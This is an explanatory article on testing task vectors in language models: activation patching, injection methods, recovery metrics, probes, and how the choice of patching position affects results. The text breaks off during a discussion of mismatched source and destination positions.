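# Testing task vectors in language models: injection experiments, null-vector controls and the choice of patching position

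## Testing whether a vector inside a language model carries a task

A task vector is a list of numbers that researchers copy out of a language model while it processes a few worked examples of a task, such as giving opposites or translating into French. They take the vector to represent the task. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. To test a task vector, researchers insert it into a second run of the same model, with no examples in the prompt, and check whether the model performs the task.

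If a vector carries a task, the model has probably condensed the examples in its prompt into something small enough to move around. That would help explain how models learn tasks from a prompt. It could also save money, since every example in a prompt uses computation and memory. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) presents task vectors as a way to avoid that overhead without training.

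### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and predicts the next token from the ones so far. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model that appears often in this literature, has 28 layers. The vectors form a grid with one column per token position and one row per layer. Researchers call these intermediate vectors activations.

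The vector that a position carries up its column is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only by taking input from it and adding output to it. Its length runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give, with notation slightly simplified, the stream at position $p$ after layer $\ell$ is

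$$h_\ell^{(p)} = h_{\ell-1}^{(p)} + a_\ell^{(p)} + m_\ell^{(p)}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention and $m$ the output of the MLP. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Since every layer only adds, the stream at any point is the original token vector plus everything that the layers below have contributed. Overwriting the stream in one cell therefore discards all of that at once, whereas adding a vector to it leaves the old contents in place underneath.

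The MLP works on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. An attention layer has several heads. At a given position, a head scores the positions it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to the stream the weighted sum of vectors it computes from those positions. In a model that generates text from left to right, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones.

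This limits which activations an intervention can affect. Suppose a researcher changes the residual stream at position $p$ just after layer $\ell$. Layers 1 to $\ell$ stay the same at other positions because they have already been computed. Positions before $p$ stay the same in every layer because they cannot attend to $p$. The change can spread only to later layers at position $p$ and, through attention from layer $\ell+1$ onwards, to later positions.

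The model computes its next token from the residual stream at the last position after the top layer. A change at an earlier position can affect that token only if attention in a later layer carries it to the last position, so a change made there after the top layer has no effect. Replacing the stream at the last position after the top layer completely determines the prediction, so an experimenter who patches there copies an answer and learns nothing about whether the vector carries a task.

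### One antonym prompt, position by position

In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Take this few-shot prompt, in which a slash stands for a line break:

> Q: hot / A: cold / Q: tall / A: short / Q: early / A:

The prompt doesn't mention opposites, yet a capable model continues with "late". Two examples are enough to show the parts of a prompt, but real experiments mostly use more, often between five and ten.

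| Position | Token | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Q, colon | format tokens |
| 3 | hot | example input |
| 4–6 | line break, A, colon | format tokens |
| 7 | cold | example output |
| 8–10 | line break, Q, colon | format tokens |
| 11 | tall | example input |
| 12–14 | line break, A, colon | format tokens |
| 15 | short | example output |
| 16–18 | line break, Q, colon | format tokens |
| 19 | early | query |
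| 20–21 | line break, A | format tokens |
| 22 | colon | final prompt token |

The numbering assumes that every word and every line break is a single token, which isn't always true. Many models also put a beginning-of-text marker in front, which shifts every index by one. It is safer to print the token list before relying on an index.

Six of these positions hold a colon, but they are not interchangeable. The colon at position 6 comes after "hot" and before any complete pair, so its column cannot contain evidence that the task is antonyms. The colon at position 14 follows one complete pair. The colon at position 22 follows both pairs and the query, and is where the model has to produce the answer.

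The matching zero-shot prompt contains only a query, such as "Q: wide / A:". It has six tokens, so its final prompt token is at position 6. A model might continue it with a definition or a remark about measurements, since nothing in it indicates that the answer should be an opposite.

### The experiment, and the method behind it

In the donor run, the researcher feeds the model the few-shot prompt and records the residual stream at position 22 after some middle layer. In the recipient run, the model gets "Q: wide / A:". At the same layer, the researcher overwrites the residual stream at the final colon with the recorded vector, or adds the vector to it, and then lets the remaining layers run. If the patched run produces "narrow" when the unpatched zero-shot run did not, and the same holds over many queries, then the vector was enough to produce antonym-like answers. The two runs use different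 queries because, if both used "early", a vector that contained only the answer "late" would pass the test.

This is a case of activation patching, which means overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Researchers also call it interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis, though some of these names also have narrower meanings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the clean run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. The corrupted run, on "The Colosseum is in", gives the baseline. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with the one saved from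 the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation matters for the answer.

To measure how far it comes back, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference: the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". They divide the patch's gain over the corrupted run by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. The same fraction, with accuracies in place of logits, gives the recovery of a task vector:

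$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}{\text{few-shot accuracy} - \text{zero-shot accuracy}}$$

With made-up accuracies of 10% zero-shot, 90% few-shot and 70% after patching, the recovery is 60/80, or 0.75.

Patching can also run the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to explain why neither result implies the other. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, although damaging A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A works and damaging A doesn't break the behaviour. Task-vector injection patches in the restoring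 direction, so by itself it tests only sufficiency.

Injection also departs from textbook patching because it compares prompts that differ in several ways. Heimersheim and Nanda advise choosing two similar prompts that differ in some key fact, because a positive result shows only that the activation has to do with *the difference between the two prompts*. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" is a narrow change, but a few-shot prompt differs from a zero-shot prompt in everything the examples supply, including the antonym relation, the expectation of a one-word answer and the kind of word that usually comes next. A vector could restore some of these without the others.

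The choice of baseline can affect the results considerably, even in ordinary patching experiments. In a study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in patching effects around layer 16 when they added random noise to the subject's token vectors, but no salient peak there when they swapped the subject for a similar one.

### Why reading the task out is not enough

An approach that takes less work is to collect activations from prompts for different tasks, such as antonyms and translation, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the task from an activation. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the task, but not whether the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this as a main limitation of the method.

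*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes three numbers $i, j, k$ and computes the internal values $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. Its output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the second value. For the input 2, 3, 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but changing that 5 to 500 leaves the output at 9 because the network doesn't use the first value to compute its output.

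This also happens in trained language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property even from models that could not use it for their task. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma V3 models on prompts with the same "Q:" and "A:" format as the antonym prompt. They trained linear probes to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt contained, and the probes succeeded on tokens throughout the context. They then patched activations from various format tokens into the corresponding tokens of zero-shot prompts, searching for the best layer each time. Patching the colon before the answer restored most tasks. Patching most other format tokens did not do so robustly, although probes identified the task just as well there. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position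 Intervention Fails*, report a larger gap, with perfect probe accuracy at a single position but no transfer from it.

Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can mislead. Later layers may never use the information it finds, a very flexible probe may fit noise, or the probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property. The last problem is a real concern for tasks, because a classifier can separate antonym prompts from country–capital prompts by detecting city names, with no representation of either rule. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with interventions such as patching. That seems right for task-vector experiments. A probe can suggest where to look, but its accuracy should not count as evidence that the vector works.

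### Two papers from 2023, and a name with two meanings

Two groups began this line of work independently. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, moved the activation of the final prompt token from a few-shot run into a zero-shot run and recovered most of the few-shot accuracy. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced much of the effect to a small set of attention heads and summed their average outputs into a "function vector". Later methods differ in where the vector comes from and how it is injected. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) describes several, including vectors derived from activation differences between example inputs and outputs.

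The name "task vector" is older, and it first meant something else. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on a task, which means training it further on data for that task, and subtracted the old weights from the new:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pre-trained}}$$

Adding a multiple of $\tau$ to the original weights makes the model better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. $\tau$ has one entry for every weight it changes, potentially billions, and the edit affects every later input until someone undoes it. An activation-space task vector has only as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, needs no training, and affects only the runs in which someone injects it. Hendel and colleagues say in a footnote that they are overloading the term. Both senses remain in use, so an unexplained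 "task vector" in a title could mean either. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), for example, uses the term in the weight-space sense.

### What a sceptic would ask

Suppose the experiment has worked, and "Q: wide / A:" now yields "narrow".

Any large vector might have produced this result. Injecting one into the middle of a network disturbs the network, and the disturbance alone might stop the model from starting a definition and make it produce a common adjective instead, which will sometimes be correct. Ilharco and colleagues addressed the same problem for weights. Subtracting a vector for toxic text cut a GPT-2 model's toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a random vector of the same magnitude left the figure at 4.8%, so they could attribute the drop to the vector's content. For activations, the equivalent control is a null vector, which the researcher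 injects in the same way but builds to carry no information about the tested task.

The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of patching position could easily change the conclusion. Someone who had patched only the "Q" might have concluded that the model forms no movable representation of the task, but patching the colon at the end of the same prompt would have shown that it does.

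The model may be performing a different task from the one intended. "Wide" and "narrow" are opposites, but people also often say them together, as they do "hot" and "cold". A vector that made the model name the word most often said with the query would give many of the same answers as a vector for antonyms, and accuracy on those words could not distinguish the two.

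## How to extract a task vector and inject it

Most experiments with task vectors use or vary the procedure of Hendel and colleagues or that of Todd and colleagues. Both groups got the model to do the task, but their accuracy figures are hard to compare because Hendel's group overwrote the recipient's activation, Todd's group added to it, and the two groups counted correct answers differently.

### Copying one activation from the final arrow

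Hendel and colleagues wrote their prompts with arrows, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". They proposed that the first $L$ layers condense the examples into a vector at the final arrow, and that the remaining layers apply this vector to the query. With $S$ for the examples, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the whole model, the proposal is

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

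where $\mathcal{A}$ is the work of the first $L$ layers and $f$ the work of the rest. This is a strong claim. It requires that $\theta$ not depend on the query, and that $f$ not go back to the examples. In an ordinary few-shot run, attention gives every layer at the arrow access to both, so the experimenters had to cut these dependencies themselves:

1. They put a dummy query after the examples, such as "Plum →", when the query they wanted answered was "Corn".
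2. They ran the model and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. They started a new run on "Corn →" alone.
4. At the arrow, after layer $L$, they overwrote the residual stream with $\theta$, let the remaining layers run, and recorded the next token.

The dummy query keeps the answer out of the vector, as "early" does in the antonym experiment. A more direct method is to keep the real query and block attention to it in the first $L$ layers, but this worked poorly when the experimenters tried it. They don't explain why, but an arrow that can't attend to the word before it is probably unlike anything in the model's training data.

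The new run contains no examples for the later layers to use. Its arrow could be any other token, because the overwrite replaces everything that the first $L$ layers computed at that position.

To test whether the dummy query or the choice of examples shapes $\theta$ more than the task does, the group made 50 vectors per task with LLaMA 7B, varying both the query and the examples. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. This is some evidence that the task matters more, but, like a successful probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

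The main experiment covered 18 tasks with one-token answers in letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. The seven models were versions of LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-J with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The group picked $L$ by trying different layers on separate data. On average across the tasks, the injected vector kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. Zero-shot accuracy was only 10–20%.

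"Kept" here means patched accuracy divided by few-shot accuracy, which is not the same as recovery because it ignores the zero-shot baseline. The per-task results show how much this can matter:

| Model and task | Zero-shot | Patched | Few-shot | Share kept | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
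| Pythia 2.8B, English to French | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

The antonym result is good on both measures. The list result looks even better by the share kept, but LLaMA 30B could already do that task without examples, so the vector had almost nothing to add. The recovery of 0.50 also means little there, since the whole gap is four percentage points. Pythia's French result is mostly a failure, which doesn't show in an average over 18 tasks. Surprisingly, GPT-J did better at naming the next letter of the alphabet with the vector (100%) than with the actual examples (86%).

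### Summing the outputs of selected heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a vector similar to the arrow vector. They averaged the residual stream at the final prompt token over many antonym prompts and added this "layer average" to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J. When they added it at layer 12, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the final token. They searched only heads because only attention moves information between positions.

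Their prompts used the "Q:" and "A:" format with ten examples. For each head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they first computed its mean output at the final token over a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts for task $t$:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Each prompt has its own query, so averaging across prompts dilutes what is specific to any one query. The dummy query in the arrow procedure serves roughly the same purpose.

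Next they needed to know which heads matter. They built shuffled-label prompts, which look like normal few-shot prompts except that each input has a random output, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "late". The model can't infer the rule from these. The researchers ran it on such a prompt $\tilde{p}$, replaced the output of one head with that head's mean from the proper prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ went up. This is the causal indirect effect:

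$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If it is 0.10 before the replacement and 0.14 after (made-up numbers), the effect is 0.04. Averaging over the shuffled prompts $\tilde{P}_t$, 25 per task, and over the set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$ gives each head one score, the average indirect effect:

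$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t} \; \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})$$

The highest score in GPT-J was about 0.05, so no head does much by itself. The group took the ten best of the model's 448 heads as the set $\mathcal{A}$. At the final token, these heads attend mostly to the example outputs, which in the antonym prompt are "cold" and "short". The function vector is the sum of their mean outputs:

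$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The score averages over tasks, so every task uses the same ten heads. The vectors for antonyms and capital cities differ only in the mean outputs that are summed.

Todd and colleagues then added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the final prompt token, about a third of the way up the model, which in GPT-J is layer 9 of 28. One of the ten heads is in layer 24, so its output enters the stream about fifteen layers earlier than it normally would. They argue that this is acceptable because all layers write to a shared vector space and swapping adjacent layers changes little, but fifteen layers is a much larger shift than a swap of adjacent layers. It seems best to think of the function vector as a construction that works, rather than as a copy of any state the model is ever in.

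Over six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals), the accuracies were:

| Model and injection | Zero-shot recipient | Shuffled-label recipient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing injected | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J, layer average | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing injected | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

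On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% with a function vector in zero-shot prompts.

These accuracies count only the queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. Few-shot accuracy on that subset is therefore 100%, and GPT-J's zero-shot recovery is (57.5 − 5.5) / (100 − 5.5), or 0.55. Comparing 57.5% with an unfiltered few-shot accuracy of, say, 80% would overstate how well the vector did. When the group repeated the GPT-J tests on all queries, accuracy fell only slightly, and only on a few tasks, so the filter doesn't seem to inflate the results much.

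### Overwriting and adding

Let $h$ be the recipient's residual stream at the final prompt token after the chosen layer, and $h'$ its value after the injection. Overwriting and adding are, respectively,

$$h' = v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. Todd and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$. Other methods tune it, among them I2CL, which *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes as fitting its scaling on labelled validation data.

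Overwriting the activation at the final colon in "Q: wide / A:" deletes any information about "wide" that attention has already brought there. The activations at "wide" don't change, so attention can bring the information to the colon again if the heads that do this are in later layers. Overwriting also copies in the donor prompt's whole state at that position, including traces of the dummy query and the prediction of a one-word answer.

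Adding $v$ keeps the information about "wide", but it also keeps whatever was pushing the model towards a definition, and $v$ has to outweigh that. If $v$ is a full residual-stream activation, adding it also counts twice whatever the donor and recipient share at this position, which is a lot (both are colons after an "A", for example). A sum of ten head outputs contains much less of this shared material.

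That could be part of why the layer average did so badly in zero-shot prompts. It is taken from the same position as the arrow vector of Hendel and colleagues, yet it reached only 9.5%, while theirs kept most of the few-shot accuracy. But they also searched for the best layer, used one prompt instead of an average over many, and tested different tasks, so we can't tell from the two papers which of these differences mattered. The layer average reached 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12, which suggests that the choice of layer explains at least some of the gap.

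Descriptions of the arrow method can be confusing here, because some authors write it as addition. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, define the vector as the few-shot activation minus the zero-shot one, and add this difference to the zero-shot run. Substituting it into the formula for adding with $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$h' = h + (h_{\text{few-shot}} - h) = h_{\text{few-shot}}$$

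which is overwriting under another name. The equality holds only if the researcher recomputes the difference for every recipient query. Someone who averages the difference over many queries and reuses it is really adding, and the recipient keeps its information about the query. A methods section may not make clear which of these happened, so it's worth checking the code.

A result from Yang and colleagues gives some idea of how much overwriting can reduce accuracy even when the task stays the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took an eight-example prompt for the right task and overwrote its final token's activation at the middle layer with the activation from another eight-example prompt for the same task. Accuracy fell from just under 80% to 56%, probably because the activation already contained information about its own query by layer 16, and overwriting replaced this with information about another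 query. Adding a function vector did less damage, leaving accuracy at 75%, but the order was reversed on Llama 3 8B, with 76% after overwriting and 54% after adding.

Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers, and doesn't itself contain the step from a word to its opposite. They argue that the same fixed vector $v$ has to turn "wide" into "narrow" and "narrow" into "wide". If adding $v$ simply shifted one word's vector $w$ onto its opposite $w'$, then $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$, so $2v = 0$ and $v$ would have to be zero. They also find that the effect nearly vanishes when the vector is added in the last layers, which fits this conclusion, since few layers remain to carry out the computation.

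The injected vector can also vary with the query. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes multiplying the zero-shot activation by a fitted matrix and adding the product after the top layer. On eight classification datasets, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 63.5% to 75.5%, compared with 82.7% when the prompt included examples. The method is therefore a substitute for a long prompt that takes less compute. Its success is little evidence that the model stores a task in one vector, because the injection changes with the query and comes just before the answer is read off.

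### What the recipient prompt already contains

In a zero-shot recipient prompt, the vector has to supply both the rule and the answer format, because an output that starts a sentence is scored as wrong even if the model has the rule right. A shuffled-label recipient prompt already shows the format, and its random outputs are still opposites, cities or French words, so mainly the rule is missing. The model can guess some tasks from such a prompt even when every example is wrong, which explains how GPT-J could score 39.1% on shuffled prompts with nothing injected.

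The layer average shows how far the choice of recipient can change a verdict. Its recovery was 0.04 in zero-shot prompts and 0.66 in shuffled-label ones. It would be wrong to conclude from the 0.04 that the vector contains nothing about the rule, and equally wrong to conclude from the 0.66 that it could replace the examples. (Shuffled-label prompts have another use, as a source of null vectors.)

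A harder test is to give the recipient good examples of some other task. Hendel and colleagues did this with pairs of tasks that take the same inputs but need different outputs. The prompt demonstrated one task, and they overwrote the final arrow with a vector from the other:

| Task in the prompt | Injected task | Accuracy on the prompt's task, unpatched | Accuracy on the injected task, patched |
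|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In the unpatched runs, which serve as the baseline, the model named the next letter 92% of the time. The next letter is never the capital of the one before, so at most 8% of those answers could have been correct for the upper-case task. Injecting the vector raised accuracy on that task to 77%, even though the next-letter examples were still in the prompt and every later layer could still attend to them. For these tasks, the later layers therefore seem to depend far more on the vector at the arrow than on attending to the examples again.

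The result is limited because the group reports only the injected task's accuracy in the patched runs. The other 23% of answers may have followed the examples or been wrong for both tasks. The patch also replaced the prompt task's vector with the injected one. Adding the injected vector instead would have been a tougher test, because both vectors could then have affected the answer.

Todd and colleagues tried something similar with ordinary sentences. They took the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", put a word in place of x, and added the antonym vector. GPT-J produced an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% with it. In one case it wrote that "injure" can be understood as a synonym for "heal". The scoring was looser than in the zero-shot tests because the antonym only had to appear within the next five tokens. The researchers also added the vector again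 at each new token. Still, the vector raised the rate without any examples or the "Q:" and "A:" format, in a sentence that calls for a synonym. The vectors also worked in 20 other few-shot formats, raising average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely between formats.

### How the 2023 figures have held up

The original result for the arrow vector replicates well on old models, namely GPT-J (2021) and the LLaMA and Pythia models (2023). Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, re-ran the 18 tasks on five of them. Average accuracy was 12.5% zero-shot, 48.2% with the function vector, 75.8% with the arrow vector and 90.8% with 15 examples, so the arrow vector kept 83% of few-shot accuracy. The function vector's earlier win over the layer average does not contradict this result, because the layer average was a weak stand-in for the arrow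 method.

In the same experiment, one example in the prompt brought accuracy to 64.3% and five brought it to 86.8%, so the arrow vector's accuracy falls between the two. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an injected task vector works like a single representative example. If so, the arrow vector must work like a better example than most, since a typical one gives lower accuracy.

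Both methods work less well on newer models and other kinds of task. On the eight classification datasets mentioned above, which include film-review sentiment and news topics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.5% zero-shot and 82.7% with 30 examples. The arrow vector reached 70.8% and the function vector 66.8%, recoveries of 0.38 and 0.17. On one dataset, which asks whether a sentence is subjective, examples raised Llama 2 13B's score from 50% to 82%, but neither vector changed it. The figure of 80–90% comes from one-word tasks on models that are now several generations old, so it isn't a good guide to the score to expect today.

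### Training the vector instead

An extracted vector can only be as good as the activations it comes from. Yang and colleagues did without the few-shot run altogether. They added a vector $\theta$ to the final token of zero-shot prompts at a chosen layer, kept the model's weights fixed, and used gradient descent to find the $\theta$ that minimises

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

which is small when the model gives the correct answer $y$ a high probability. This takes labelled data, though not a lot. For antonyms they used 240 word pairs for training, 160 to decide when to stop and 400 to test the result.

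The trained vector reached 83.5% accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, when injected at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. The arrow vector reached 37.8% and the function vector 37.3%, while eight examples in the prompt gave just under 80%. Trained vectors also kept some of their effect in late layers, where extracted ones fail. They worked at unusual positions too, scoring 78% at the fourth token of the prompt, compared with 2% for the arrow method.

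Ding and colleagues trained two vectors and added them to the input embeddings, the token vectors that enter the first layer. They added one to the final prompt token and the tokens that introduce the answer, and the other to the rest of the prompt. This gave 91.5% on the 18 tasks, slightly more than 15 examples did. In Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images, the correct answer often ranked first among the possible answers to the task even before any injection, yet the model almost never produced it. It was the vector at the end of the prompt that got the model to answer. A good part of the improvement over a very low zero-shot score may therefore come from the model picking up the answer format, and this could well be true of extracted vectors too.

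Trained vectors are weak evidence about in-context learning. Gradient descent selects a vector for producing the right answers, whether or not the model would form a similar one from examples. Yang and colleagues find that their vectors push later activations towards those of a few-shot run, but they studied this on a single sentiment dataset, and the model may have several internal ways of producing the word "positive".

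A trained vector helps explain a failed extraction. The 2% at the fourth token could mean that nothing injected there can affect the answer, or that the few-shot run leaves no usable task vector at that position. Since a trained vector works at the same position, the problem must be what the researchers copied from the few-shot run.

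## Choosing a single token position to patch

An injection experiment involves two positions. Researchers take the vector from one position in the donor run and put it into another position in the recipient run. Papers often mention only one, because in the usual set-up both are the final prompt token. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, keep them apart by writing a patch as

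$$\bar{h}^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f\big(h^{\,\ell}_{i}\big)$$

where $i$ and $\ell$ are the position and layer that the vector comes from, $i^*$ and $\ell^*$ are the position and layer it goes to, and $f$ is anything the researcher does to it on the way. When Hendel and colleagues moved the arrow's activation, $i$ and $i^*$ were the last arrows of two prompts of different lengths, $\ell$ and $\ell^*$ were the same layer, and $f$ changed nothing.

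A result can be hard to interpret when the position a vector is taken from and the position it is inserted at change together. Yang and colleagues got only 2% accuracy from the arrow method at the fourth token, but they took the vector from the fourth token of a few-shot prompt and inserted it at the fourth token of a zero-shot one. If they counted from the start of both prompts, as their description suggests, the source token lies inside the first example. In the antonym prompt, it would be the line break after "hot". No complete pair comes before it, so its activation can't contain evidence about the task. In that case, the failure isn't evidence against inserting a vector at position 4.

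### Why the final prompt token is the usual choice

The final prompt token is a useful source because it can attend to every example and to the query, and the model needs the task there in order to answer. Several studies find that information from the examples collects at this token. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification datasets and found that early layers gather information about each example at its label (the counterpart of "cold" and "short" in the antonym prompt), and deep layers draw on the labels to form the prediction. Part of the evidence is a correlation between the attention that labels receive and the model's answer. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) used interventions on Gemma 2 2B and found a similar sequence on five tasks, in which the model first refines its representation of each example using the others and then combines them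 to predict the next token. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses function vectors at the last token, and finds that a linear combination of contributions from the individual examples approximates such a vector well.

As a destination, the final prompt token is convenient because the residual stream carries the vector straight up to the point where the model computes its answer. A vector at an earlier position $p$ has to get there through attention. Suppose a researcher adds $\delta$ to the stream at $p$. Using the formula that Yang and colleagues give for an attention head, and ignoring layer normalisation, the head's output at the final token $N$ in the next layer changes by about

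$$\Delta a_N \approx c_{p,N}\, W_O W_V\, \delta$$

Here $c_{p,N}$ is the attention weight that the head gives to $p$ when it computes its output at $N$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed matrices that determine which parts of a vector the head passes on. (The patch also alters the attention weights themselves, which the approximation leaves out.)

So at least one later head has to attend to $p$, and its matrices have to preserve the part of $\delta$ that carries the task. A head with an attention weight of 0.02 on $p$ passes on a fiftieth of what it would if it attended only to $p$. The contributions of many heads can add up, and the vector can also move in stages, for instance from the first colon of "Q: wide / A:" to "wide" and from there to the final colon. But enough layers have to remain above the patch for the model to move the vector and then apply the task.

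Patching into an earlier position $p$ can also fail in two other ways. Heads that would attend to $p$ in a few-shot run may not do so in a zero-shot run, since the attention scores depend on the recipient's own activations. And if the patch comes after layer 14, for example, later tokens may already have copied information from the old contents of $p$ in the first 14 layers, and overwriting $p$ doesn't remove that information from them.

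### Five format tokens and their counterparts

Li and colleagues tested how much the position matters by moving the patch from token to token. They used the pretrained Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and 14 tasks with short answers. The tasks included finding antonyms, naming capital cities and translating English to French. Others asked for the colour in a list of three words, the last of five words, the length of a word, or the number of fruits in a list. Most tasks had 512 query–answer pairs.

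Besides the final colon, they took vectors from four other format tokens and put each into the token with the same role in a zero-shot prompt. In the antonym example the pairs would be:

| Token | Position in the few-shot donor | Position in "Q: wide / A:" |
|---|---|---|
| "Q" before the query | 17 | 1 |
| Colon after that "Q" | 18 | 2 |
| Line break before "A" | 20 | 4 |
| "A" | 21 | 5 |
| Final colon | 22 | 6 |

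They used dummy queries in the donor prompts and overwrote the recipient's activation at the same layer the donor activation came from. For each task and model, they chose the layer using 50 queries, with eight examples in the prompt, and tested on the remaining queries. They repeated this search for every token, so a failure at "A" is unlikely to be due only to using the layer that worked best for the final colon. An answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly. This rule can reject good answers for antonyms and translations, which often have several, but it applied to every condition.

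Patching at the final colon restored performance on most tasks. Vectors from prompts with more examples, up to 32, worked better, and on 12 of the 14 tasks they improved roughly in step with the model's few-shot accuracy. The exceptions were counting colours and counting fruits. On these tasks, even vectors from 32 examples recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy in all three models, although the models themselves got much better at counting with more examples. Patching at the usual position can therefore fail on tasks that the model has clearly learned from the prompt.

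At the other four tokens, accuracy after patching was close to zero on most tasks, however many examples the donor prompt contained. Patching had some success at naming the company behind a product, picking the colour from a list that also contained animals, and picking the first of five words. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the answer often starts with the first token of the query, as when the model must pick "envelope" from a list that begins with "envelope". A vector that only made the model repeat the start of the query would score well on such items.

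The probes identified the task at all five tokens, where chance accuracy was about 7%. They also did well on a subset of nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, so they can't have relied only on which words appeared. The overall pattern held in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, though patches from "Q" sometimes worked there. In Qwen3 it also held for function vectors, for which the researchers selected heads separately at each token. They couldn't get function vectors to work in zero-shot prompts on Gemma 3, even at the final colon, and suspect that Gemma's normalisation and growing activations are the cause.

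### When source and destination differ

A patch from "A" to "A" can fail for two reasons. The donor's "A" may not contain anything that can make the recipient perform the task, or it may contain a usable vector that the recipient's later layers don't carry from "A" to the answer. Matched patches don't distinguish between these explanations because they change the donor and recipient positions together.

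In an appendix, Li and colleagues kept one of the patch's two token positions fixed and varied the other. They searched again for the best layer with each pair of positions, and excluded every query whose correct answer was the query's first word.

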